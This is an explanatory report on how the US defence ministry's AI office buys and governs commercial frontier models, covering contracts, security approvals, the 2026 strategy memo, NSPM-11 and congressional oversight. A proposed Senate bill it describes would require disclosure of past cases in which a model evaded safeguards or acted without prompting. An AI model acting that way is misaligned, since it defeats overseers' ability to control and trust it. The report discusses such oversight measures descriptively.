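# How defence ministry AI offices set priorities for commercial frontier model providers

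## What a defence AI office is and how it buys models

A defence AI office is the unit in a defence ministry responsible for adopting artificial intelligence across the armed forces. The United States opened one in 2018, and France, the United Kingdom and other countries have since created their own. These offices buy frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that develop and supply the models, known as providers, sell much the same technology to civilian customers. A ministry therefore has to tell providers what the armed forces want from the models and agree on terms with them.

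The American office belongs to the Defense Department, which has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025. The office was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) until November 2026 and is now the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). Under a February 2022 memo, the office was to lead data and AI strategy and policy, remove internal obstacles to using data and AI, and build digital infrastructure that the rest of the department could share. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) reproduces part of the memo.

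Much of the office's daily work is running that shared software. It manages Advana, a data analysis platform that began as a tool for the department's comptroller, and the War Data Platform, which is meant to supply AI tools with usable data. Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that no AI tool will succeed until the department has its "data house in order". The office also sets standards, such as how data must be structured so that different companies' products can work together. It works with the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field of war. According to the CDAO's own account of its history, it is building a network of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) with the command for the Indo-Pacific, and the network's first uses include targeting. In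 mid-2026, the CDAO's staff page listed deputies for warfighting, intelligence, internal administration and policy.

### From the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to the Super Intelligence Office

The office began as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department set up in June 2018 under its chief information officer. The centre coordinated AI projects costing more than $15 million a year and started with fairly modest subjects, such as predicting when equipment would need maintenance. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, ordered the creation of its successor, the CDAO. The new office combined the centre with the Advana team and the Defense Digital Service, a group of software specialists, and reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official.

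That direct line lasted until 14 August 2025, when Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The CDAO (2025) said the move was meant to speed up AI adoption. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion", and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the 2018 centre, thought the armed forces would conclude that AI was not a priority. Supporters answered that the move would bring research and deployment closer together. Use of the office's products has grown quickly since then, which counts against Shanahan's prediction. The growth does not establish how much influence the office has on its own, because its chief now reports to an official with a much wider portfolio. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* describes a January 2026 overhaul that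 placed the CDAO beside the research agency DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, all under the Under Secretary, Emil Michael.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and on 13 November the CDAO was renamed the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). Its existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that the new term doesn't mark a technical milestone or change existing rules on AI. The public has lost some information about the office, however. Its redesigned website names only its chief, Cameron Stanley, and Mapes, and Pentagon spokespersons would not tell Vincent who was running its best-known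 programme.

### Why ministries buy frontier models

Governments paid for the development of many earlier military technologies, but private companies have provided most of the funding for AI and done most of the work, for civilian markets. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) starts from this difference and studies why such companies do or do not sell to the Pentagon.

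A ministry would hesitate to build a rival model because of the cost. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's agreements with four frontier companies had a combined maximum value of $800 million. OpenAI alone had raised $40 billion from investors that March and was earning revenue at a rate of $10 billion a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. The Pentagon could in principle fund a programme of that size from its budget of roughly a trillion dollars, but it would be paying to repeat work that others had already done, and it would have to do so again for each new generation of models.

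After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the department set up Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI for almost 18 months before endorsing further investment. By July 2025, the CDAO (2025) was describing its approach as "commercial-first".

Buying a model also limits the ministry's control over it. The provider has trained the model for other customers and has its own usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with the model. The ministry needs the provider's agreement for any changes it wants.

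### The contract

The CDAO made an award to OpenAI on 16 June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. All four awards were prototype "other transaction agreements", so called because they are not standard procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs ordinary government purchases, does not apply to them.

Congress first gave this power to DARPA in 1989 and later extended it to the whole department. The two sides start from what GAO, Congress's auditor, calls "a blank sheet of paper" in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), and negotiate the terms they think the project needs. The law lets a prototype be "a novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so a chatbot that millions of people already use can qualify. The usual condition is that at least one "nontraditional" defence contractor takes part.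 This category includes companies as large as Microsoft, which GAO classes as nontraditional in its list of the largest recipients.

These agreements appeal to software companies. Bowne, a military lawyer, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its standard contracts. They wanted quick awards, negotiable terms and room to change the product as the work went on. In 2017 Congress told the department to prefer these agreements for prototyping in suitable cases, a provision that appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. In March 2025 the defense secretary made them the default for programmes on the department's software acquisition pathway. Spending commitments under such agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over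 $18 billion in 2024.

GAO's auditors were less comfortable because the exemption from the rulebook also removes some oversight of contractors' costs, and because the department could not tell them how many prototypes had led to production. Ten of 18 weapon systems they examined were due to move to standard contracts for production, partly because officials wanted to see more clearly what they were paying for.

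If the department awarded a prototype agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds, the department can give the same company the production work without another competition. A small first agreement can therefore be worth much more to a company than its initial value. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) traces this route to the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2015. The procurement record for OpenAI's award lists it as competed.

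### What the $200 million meant

Newspapers and companies reported each award as a $200 million contract. Google's announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), has that figure in its headline but uses the more careful phrase "$200 million-ceiling contract" in its text. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The obligation, the money it has legally committed, was far lower.

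The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists $1,999,998 as obligated to OpenAI at the time of award. *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the same amount for each of Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, the company through which xAI signed. The four obligations total just under $8 million, or 1% of the $800 million reported in headlines. The rest depended on options that the CDAO could choose not to exercise.

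It had not used them for OpenAI by the following spring. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, shows that by 31 March 2026 an amendment had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the award's potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. US Cyber Command signed a separate one-year agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for training on an AI platform. According to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*, the command committed the full $3.5 million ceiling, which is more than the CDAO had committed under its $200 million agreement.

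These records omit some of what the Pentagon pays for frontier models, since it also gets them through cloud companies and defence contractors. They do show that the 2025 awards were small trials in cash terms. The department disclosed little about what the trials were for. The official notices refer to "critical national security challenges", and the CDAO said in its release that the companies would develop agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of actions rather than only answering questions as a chatbot would. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

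### Security approval

After an agreement is signed, the system still needs an authorisation to operate before the model can run on a military computer. NIST's *Approval to Operate* defines this as a senior federal official's decision to let an information system run and to explicitly accept the risk of doing so, based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls.

How strict the controls are depends on the data. The Pentagon sorts the information that it keeps in commercial clouds into impact levels, of which four are in use, as Akamai's *What Is IL5* sets out:

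| Impact level | Data it covers |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Information approved for public release |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information: not secret, but with legal limits on sharing |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information and data from national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret |

Top Secret material lies above this scale and needs separate approval.

The Defense Information Systems Agency checks cloud services by adding military controls to FedRAMP, the federal government's approval scheme for such services. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes how the IL6 test combines these controls with the stricter FedRAMP standard. A service that passes receives a provisional authorisation, such as the one at IL5 recorded in Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. The official responsible for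 a particular system can then rely on that result and look at what the system adds.

All of this concerns whether data will stay safe. Testing and evaluation check whether the model gives correct answers about a supply route or a satellite image, and research and prototype contracts may not require them. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, Heidy Khlaaf of the institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, objected to this gap. Khlaaf argued that commercial popularity is no evidence of fitness for military work, and that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for safety-critical systems. The objection has force here because the 2025 agreements were legally prototype agreements, but their stated subject was national security.

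### Hosting and access

The model then has to run somewhere with the right approval, so a provider without an approved cloud needs a partner that has one. Anthropic's Claude Gov models, made for national security customers, run on Amazon Web Services infrastructure. OpenAI's models reached the highest classification level through Microsoft's Azure cloud some months before OpenAI signed its own agreement with the CDAO, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

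One of the two main ways staff reach the models is through a general-purpose chat service. In July 2025 this was the Army's Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace, which was open to the combatant commands and the central staffs. Later that year the CDAO launched GenAI.mil, an internal portal where all the department's military, civilian and contract personnel can use commercial models on data up to IL5. In 2026 the office counted a million users and nearly 40 million prompts. That is about 40 prompts per person since the launch, so many must be occasional users. By May, when the department signed up more suppliers for the portal, the number of users had passed 1.3 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

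The other way is through software that military staff already use for a particular job, with a model built into it. The most important example is the Maven Smart System, which the SIO oversees and the data analysis company Palantir built. Commanders and intelligence staff use it to combine reports and sensor data into one picture of a battlefield and to plan operations. According to GovCIO Media's *DoW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation*, Stanley has said that Maven helped to identify and coordinate attacks on 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 strikes on Iran. Stanley runs the office responsible for Maven and has a strong incentive to promote it, and the figure does not separate the contribution of the commercial models from that of the rest of the software.

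### Direct supply and supply through a contractor

The Pentagon gets the models inside Maven under different contracts from those the CDAO buys for itself. In direct supply, the office and the provider negotiate and sign an agreement. In supply through a contractor, the ministry buys a finished product from a company such as Palantir, which has its own agreement with the provider. The provider may then have no contract with the ministry for that use, and its usage policy applies to military users only through the contractor's terms.

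Anthropic supplied the department both directly and through a contractor. It described its July 2025 award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes directly with the department, some of them adapted with the department's own data. In the same announcement, it said that Palantir had already integrated Claude into work on classified networks. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer, attributes the wide use of Claude in the department to the Palantir route. So when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over terms in early 2026, ending the direct agreement would not have removed Claude from military systems. The department also had to deal with the contractors that had built the model into their products.

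## Who sets the priorities and who can check them

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over a contract term, the last stage of a process that begins well above the office doing the buying. The process starts with a mandate, an official's authority to act on a subject. The official uses that authority to announce priorities, which are things the armed forces want more of, such as speed. A priority does not bind a company until the department writes it into a selection criterion or a contract. It then becomes a requirement, which a provider must meet to win or keep the work. The contract term is the exact wording both sides sign, and it determines what the company must do.

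The demand for models without the provider's own restrictions went through all of these stages. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, had the mandate, since he directs the department and its purchasing. On 9 January 2026 he signed the department's AI strategy memorandum, which states the priority that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He made this a requirement by ordering "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. In May, eight companies agreed to deploy their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). That wording is close but not identical to what Hegseth ordered, and only the signed agreements would show what each company must permit.

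Many priorities never become obligations on suppliers. The CDAO's *Organization*, a page from the office's website before the renaming, put speed at the head of three categories of work, but that doesn't require suppliers to do anything. Hegseth's rule that new models be deployable within 30 days of public release carries more weight, because he made it a primary criterion for future purchases.

### The chain of authority

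The President sets policy for the whole government through executive orders and memoranda, and the Defense Secretary applies it to the armed forces. Below the Secretary and the deputy secretary, two under secretaries matter most to providers. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, supervises the CDAO, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment oversees the department's purchasing rules. The CDAO runs the shared AI programmes and works out what to ask of the models. A contracting officer, or an agreements officer for an other transaction agreement, then signs for the government. A speech or memo from higher up changes an existing contract only when one of these officers writes the change into it, usually with the company's consent.

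Hegseth has concentrated much of this authority in Michael's hands. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, describes a memo issued on the same day as the strategy that made Michael the department's only Chief Technology Officer and replaced three coordinating bodies with a single action group under him. Breaking Defense reported that Hegseth said in a speech that Michael would have "the decision authority" and would tell him every day whether the country was gaining or losing ground in the technology competition. Mapes, the CDAO's second-in-command, told Federal News Network that the change had helped the office move much faster.

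Congress limits how far a Secretary can rearrange these offices. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2024), the department's internal watchdog, noted that the CDAO had taken over duties set by statute as well as those the department had created. The Chief Data Officer was to work with the CDAO from the start, but according to the Congressional Research Service, a defence authorisation act required the officer to keep reporting through the chief information officer. Some of the January 2026 changes also depended on Congress, including Hegseth's plan to turn the Defense Innovation Unit into a separate field activity, which was subject to congressional certification.

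### What the January 2026 strategy memo ordered

Hegseth built the memo around seven "pace-setting projects". Three are for warfighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting, Agent Network builds AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation. Two are for intelligence. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours, and Project Grant concerns deterrence, though its description ("dynamic pressure with interpretable results") gives little detail about what is being built. The last two are the chat portal GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, which is meant to produce a method for building agents for administrative work.

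Each project has a single leader, who must demonstrate progress every month to the deputy secretary and Michael. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency also had to pick at least three projects of its own to follow the seven. The CDAO ranks these by speed and impact, and the results go to the same two officials.

The memo divides the wider work as follows:

| Office | Main tasks |
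|---|---|
| CDAO | Agree a schedule with providers for new models; write objectivity benchmarks, which test whether a model answers truthfully and without ideological tuning; measure speed, use and effect on missions; enforce data sharing; bring existing AI policy into line with the memo |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Receive the monthly reports; settle disputes over data; set up a board to remove barriers |
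| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
| Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security | Open up intelligence data on the same timetable as other data |
| Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness | Approve, reject or change plans for hiring AI staff |
| Joint Staff | Report to the Secretary each quarter on how the services are building AI into their plans for fighting |

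The memo explicitly assigns the "any lawful use" task to the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, although some press reports name another official and Holland & Knight mention the task without saying whose it is. This matters to a provider that wants different wording, because the office that manages its programme is not the one Hegseth told to write the clause.

The CDAO's measurements can determine which projects survive. Hegseth wrote that decisions about future funding and which tools to drop would rest "principally" on figures for use and mission impact. Use is much easier to count than mission impact. The wide take-up of GenAI.mil shows that staff will open a chat portal, but not whether it helped anyone plan a supply route better. If officials rely on usage figures, a general chatbot will look like a better investment than a specialised tool that a few hundred analysts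 depend on, and providers will have reason to build for the larger audience.

The memo also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that the department or the executive branch made for itself rather than laws passed by Congress. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account of the effort, includes Hegseth's warning that "data hoarding is now a national security risk". He lists security approvals, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification" among the obstacles. The board could therefore waive the kind of checks that Heidy Khlaaf wanted the department to strengthen, unless a law requires them.

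The board seems unlikely to save much time. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Navy lieutenant Sean Courtney (2026) finds that the Air Force routinely takes three to six months to authorise software on its networks. He points out that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. It does not give the services a standing way to accept each other's approvals, so a waiver for one project may leave the next one waiting just as long.

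Much of this process goes through Michael. The board is his, he receives the monthly reports, and an office that refuses the CDAO's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to him. This should make decisions faster, but an official who thinks a system needs another month of testing will often have to make that case to the person responsible for speeding it up.

### Which deadlines the department met

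The dates below count from 9 January 2026.

| Deadline | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (8 February) | Choose at least three projects to follow the first seven | Military departments, commands and agencies |
| 30 days (8 February) | Send current data catalogues to the CDAO | Military departments and other components |
| 30 days (8 February) | Appoint an AI integration lead | Each service chief and combatant commander |
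| 60 days (10 March) | Submit plans for hiring and developing AI staff | Each component |
| 90 days (9 April) | Establish objectivity benchmarks as a purchasing criterion | CDAO |
| 180 days (8 July) | Put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| Six months (9 July) | Hold first demonstrations of the seven projects with their intended users | Project leaders |

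GenAI.mil was in wide use well before its July deadline. The department's agreements with eight companies also included lawful-use wording two months before the July deadline for that task. But Hegseth's order applies to any contract through which the department buys AI services, so these agreements do not show that the department finished the whole task on time.

The public has no good way to tell for most of the other tasks. The catalogues, hiring plans and monthly reports all go to officials inside the department, and Hegseth did not order anyone to publish them or send them to Congress.

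### NSPM-11

On 5 June, five months after Hegseth's memo, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which backed several of the same priorities and extended them to the intelligence agencies. It replaced a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

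NSPM-11 has four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies are to work closely with industry and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they are to adapt commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers. They may customise or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
- **Assurance:** AI systems must be reliable and controllable, and no company may be able to disable a system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
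- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

Trump told agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the pillars. The order also covers subcontracted work, which is how Claude reached many military users through Palantir. An agency may grant a waiver of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report the waiver to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. NSPM-11 defines "steerability" and "controllability" but not a "pattern of conduct", so officials have considerable discretion over which companies lose their contracts.

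Trump set two main deadlines. By 3 September, 90 days after signing, the Defense Secretary had to update Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. Other officials had the same 90 days to produce a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a plan for more computing power and a classified annex. By 3 October, 120 days after signing, officials had to change purchasing so that agencies can quickly bring in the newest models from several suppliers. The same deadline applied to standard testing methods, a joint strategy for managing AI risk, a training curriculum and partnerships to protect companies' models from theft.

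No public notice of an updated Directive 3000.09 had appeared by early December, three months after the update was due. This is weak evidence about whether the other work is finished, because the annex is meant to be secret and White House officials review the testing methods and the risk strategy before publication. Some of that work may be finished but unpublished.

Civil-liberties groups doubted the accountability pillar in particular. The privacy organisation EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The closing provisions of NSPM-11 lend this some support, because under them the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. The pillar itself adds only a duty that officials owe to their superiors,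 so a person whom an agency has unlawfully watched would have to rely on the Constitution and existing statutes, which still apply.

### What Congress can require

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, considers what Congress should do next. Congress's main instrument is the annual defence authorisation act. President Trump signed the act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth's memo, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive its provisions.

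Courtney compares the act's AI provisions with the memo. Section 1533 required the Secretary to form a team by June 2026 to assess AI models across the department, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until mid-June, to write a policy on AI security and governance that covers threats such as tampering with a model or planting hidden instructions in the text it reads. Section 1513 calls for security standards that build on the department's existing certification scheme for contractors, so companies may eventually have to meet them to win contracts. Other sections provide for protected environments for trying out AI, a steering committee on its future and AI content in the yearly cybersecurity training.

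Courtney credits the memo with speed and the act with guardrails, but complains that both lack guidance for the people running programmes on how to satisfy the two together. The conflict is sharpest over testing, which Hegseth listed among the causes of delay and Congress wants the department to standardise. Testing rules in the act override the memo. However, the department still decides how many people to assign to the work, and Congress may not learn of a staff shortage until much later.

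The Government Accountability Office found one such shortage in October 2026. According to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told the auditors that the division had been occupied with other work, including guidance on generative AI. The council stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth's memo, so the memo cannot have caused that lapse, but the push for speed came when the division was already short of staff. The auditors recommended that the department address the staffing shortage and give the council a formal charter, but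 they cannot compel it to do either.

Congress was still working on the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 in December 2026. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A later text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. Only one section in its part on research and testing has artificial intelligence in the heading, and it sets up a pilot programme for automated tools that manage data security in AI systems. The same part provides for regional test hubs.

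In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a check on the providers. Their bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would give the Defense Secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, the required disclosures would include the companies' security practices, who can access their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. The companies would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and significant flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem was material.

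The sponsors gave different reasons for the bill. Gillibrand said that the Pentagon was moving to deploy powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks wanted to stop adversaries from stealing the technology. The bill will need to make clear whether the $100 million threshold refers to an agreement's ceiling, which all four of the 2025 awards would meet, or to money committed at signing, in which case all four would fall far short. The companies would send their reports to the Pentagon, so the bill would help officials supervise providers more than it would help Congress supervise the officials.

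### What the office tells the public

Until the renaming in November 2026, the CDAO's public website listed the office's three priorities, described all seven pace-setting projects and named nine leaders, including the directors of the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform. The redesigned site leaves out most of the names and, as Vincent reported, basic details of the office's current priorities and structure.

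Hegseth's memo still makes the projects public, but the names of the people who run them are no longer available, which is the larger loss. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury was no longer in charge of Maven and that several other senior posts were empty. Savan Kong, the department's former chief experience officer, accepted that reorganisations are normal but said that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". Kong and others argued that companies, Congress and the troops who use the tools need to know who is accountable for them. A former military official warned that without transparency people could misuse the technology.

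The department did not answer the criticism directly. Its spokespersons declined to say who directs Maven and gave Vincent no updated account of the office's structure. Stanley had announced the new name before the criticism appeared, calling it "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going". The office was still changing the site in late November, so it may yet restore some of the details.

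## The argument from advantage over rival states

American officials usually point to rival states when they explain why they want commercial models quickly and without the provider's own restrictions. On 14 July 2025, when the CDAO announced its agreements with frontier companies, Doug Matty, then head of the CDAO, said that AI was transforming the department's ability to "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". He did not name the adversaries or say what the advantage consisted of.

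President Trump's administration used stronger language that same month. The White House opened *America's AI Action Plan* by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, identifies China as the main opponent in this race.

Hegseth took up the idea in his strategy memo of 9 January 2026. He called the change in warfare "a race", said that "speed wins", and once wrote of an "AI arms race". He referred to "our adversaries" and "the enemy" but named no country. He told the armed forces to build on a lead he said they already had.

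In NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He added a moral claim to the military one by accusing unnamed competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He also ordered the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI, so officials should eventually have better evidence about rivals than the public does.

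The order of 29 September 2026 changed the government's term for AI to "super intelligence". The new term covers whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to a law firm alert, Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). When Trump polled his social media followers, nearly two-thirds of the 50,000 or so who voted preferred it to "superior intelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The headline on the White House's official website on the subject, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes America as in a race for super intelligence that "we intend to win". Trump was a little more cautious on 4 December, when he said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", as quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's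 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

### Five things "advantage" can mean

These statements use "advantage" to mean several different things, and a model provider can help with some of them much more than others.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | What a provider can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | One side's best model does military tasks better than the other's | A great deal, since the provider trains the model |
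| Faster adoption | Staff get a new model, and learn to use it well, sooner | Quick delivery and support; the ministry controls approvals and training |
| Better data | One side has more useful records of its own operations, equipment and opponents | Little, since the ministry holds the data |
| More computing power | One side can train larger models or run more copies of them | Some, through the provider's own data centres and cloud partners |
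| Better results in combat | Forces achieve more or lose fewer people | Only an indirect contribution, through the other four |

Hegseth's memo claims American strengths in computing, models, entrepreneurs, capital markets and data, including "combat-proven operational data from two decades" of operations. If he is right about all of these, the remaining problem is getting the armed forces to adopt AI. The memo's rule on deploying new models within 30 days of their public release fits this view.

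The rule can do less to secure a lead over rivals in models, because the public may have had a new model for up to a month before the department deploys it, and rivals can study it too. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered agencies to help companies resist "malicious distillation attacks", in which an outsider trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. A military advantage from a publicly available model must therefore come mostly from what the armed forces add to it, such as their own data, secure networks and practice.

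### The argument in steps

No official has set out the whole argument in order, but Hegseth's memo and NSPM-11 contain most of its parts:

1. The side that adopts AI fastest gains a military advantage.
2. Rival states are adopting it fast.
3. Delay costs more than faults in the AI do.
4. Providers' limits on use and slow government approvals cause much of the delay.
5. Providers must therefore deliver sooner and with fewer limits.

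OODAloop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* argues that countries which build AI into their national security work will gain an operational and then a strategic advantage, that others risk falling behind, and that competing with China "requires speed". Each claim could be true of some uses of AI and false of others, and much of the disagreement between officials and critics arises because they have different uses in mind.

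### Does the fastest adopter gain?

Cameron Stanley's count of the targets that the Maven Smart System helped to attack in Iran is the most striking public evidence that AI can speed up a military campaign. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison, such as the number of targets the same staff could have handled with older software. Iran is also much weaker than China, so the campaign is weak evidence of whether adopting AI a few months earlier would matter between the two largest military powers.

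There is a good theoretical case that AI gives armed forces an advantage. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that AI shortens the time from detecting something to analysing it and responding, which can make operations more effective. Both work at the National Defense University, which educates senior American officers, but were giving their own views. They also point out that a commander using such a system chooses among options that the software has already filtered. If the software leaves out the best option, the commander will reach a worse decision sooner.

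Many armed forces have had a technology and used it badly. In 1940 the French army's tanks were as good as Germany's, and many had thicker armour, so late purchasing was not France's problem. But Germany had organised its tanks to fight together, with radios and close support from aircraft. Hegseth seems to accept that how forces use a technology matters, because he asked the armed forces to reinvent their procedures around AI instead of adding it to existing ones. That work takes officers' time and many exercises, and a provider can't speed it up much by delivering a model earlier.

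Jiang Yuhao, a Chinese scholar, has made a similar complaint about the civilian economy. Jiang argued that heavy spending on AI had produced few productivity gains outside the technology sector, especially in the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Jiang was writing to criticise American policy, and armies differ from companies. Still, treating adoption as the goal has a real weakness, because an organisation can adopt a tool widely and get little from it. It is safer to assume that the side that learns to use AI well will gain than to assume that the fastest adopter will, but the safer assumption gives less support to delivery deadlines.

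### What China says and what its military buys

China's government has made its interest in military AI plain for years. Its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, described "intelligent warfare" as "on the horizon". In October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the armed forces should speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. In a December 2021 position paper for a United Nations weapons conference, however, China urged the major powers to be prudent with military AI and to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage.

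Purchasing notices from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, are better evidence of what it is doing than speeches are. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined thousands of public requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, which are close to the work Maven does for American commanders.

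The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises an article by the same three researchers, who found the PLA testing AI for a wide range of uses, including unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, tracking ships, and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. The procurement notices also covered drone swarms and tools for making deepfakes.

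Many of these systems don't need a language model, but the PLA is buying language models too. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on three years of procurement documents, reports requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others, with DeepSeek appearing especially often. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of notices in the six months to October 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and found that several defence companies had won contracts to build AI tools for the PLA.

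| Whose models or products | What the PLA's notices ask for |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AI tools built on its language models, including projects for robot dogs and drone swarms |
| Alibaba | Deployment of its language models |
| iFlytek | Deployment of its language models and other algorithms |
| DJI and Unitree | Drones and robotic dogs |

The arrangement resembles American purchases of Claude through Palantir in that a defence company can supply a system built on someone else's model. DeepSeek, however, publishes its models' weights. A contractor can download, adapt and run a model without asking DeepSeek to approve each military use, so the PLA has less need to argue with a provider about usage policies. American officials therefore have reason to worry that their own suppliers' limits put them at a disadvantage. The Pentagon can also use open models, as NSPM-11 allows, but the most capable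 American models are closed.

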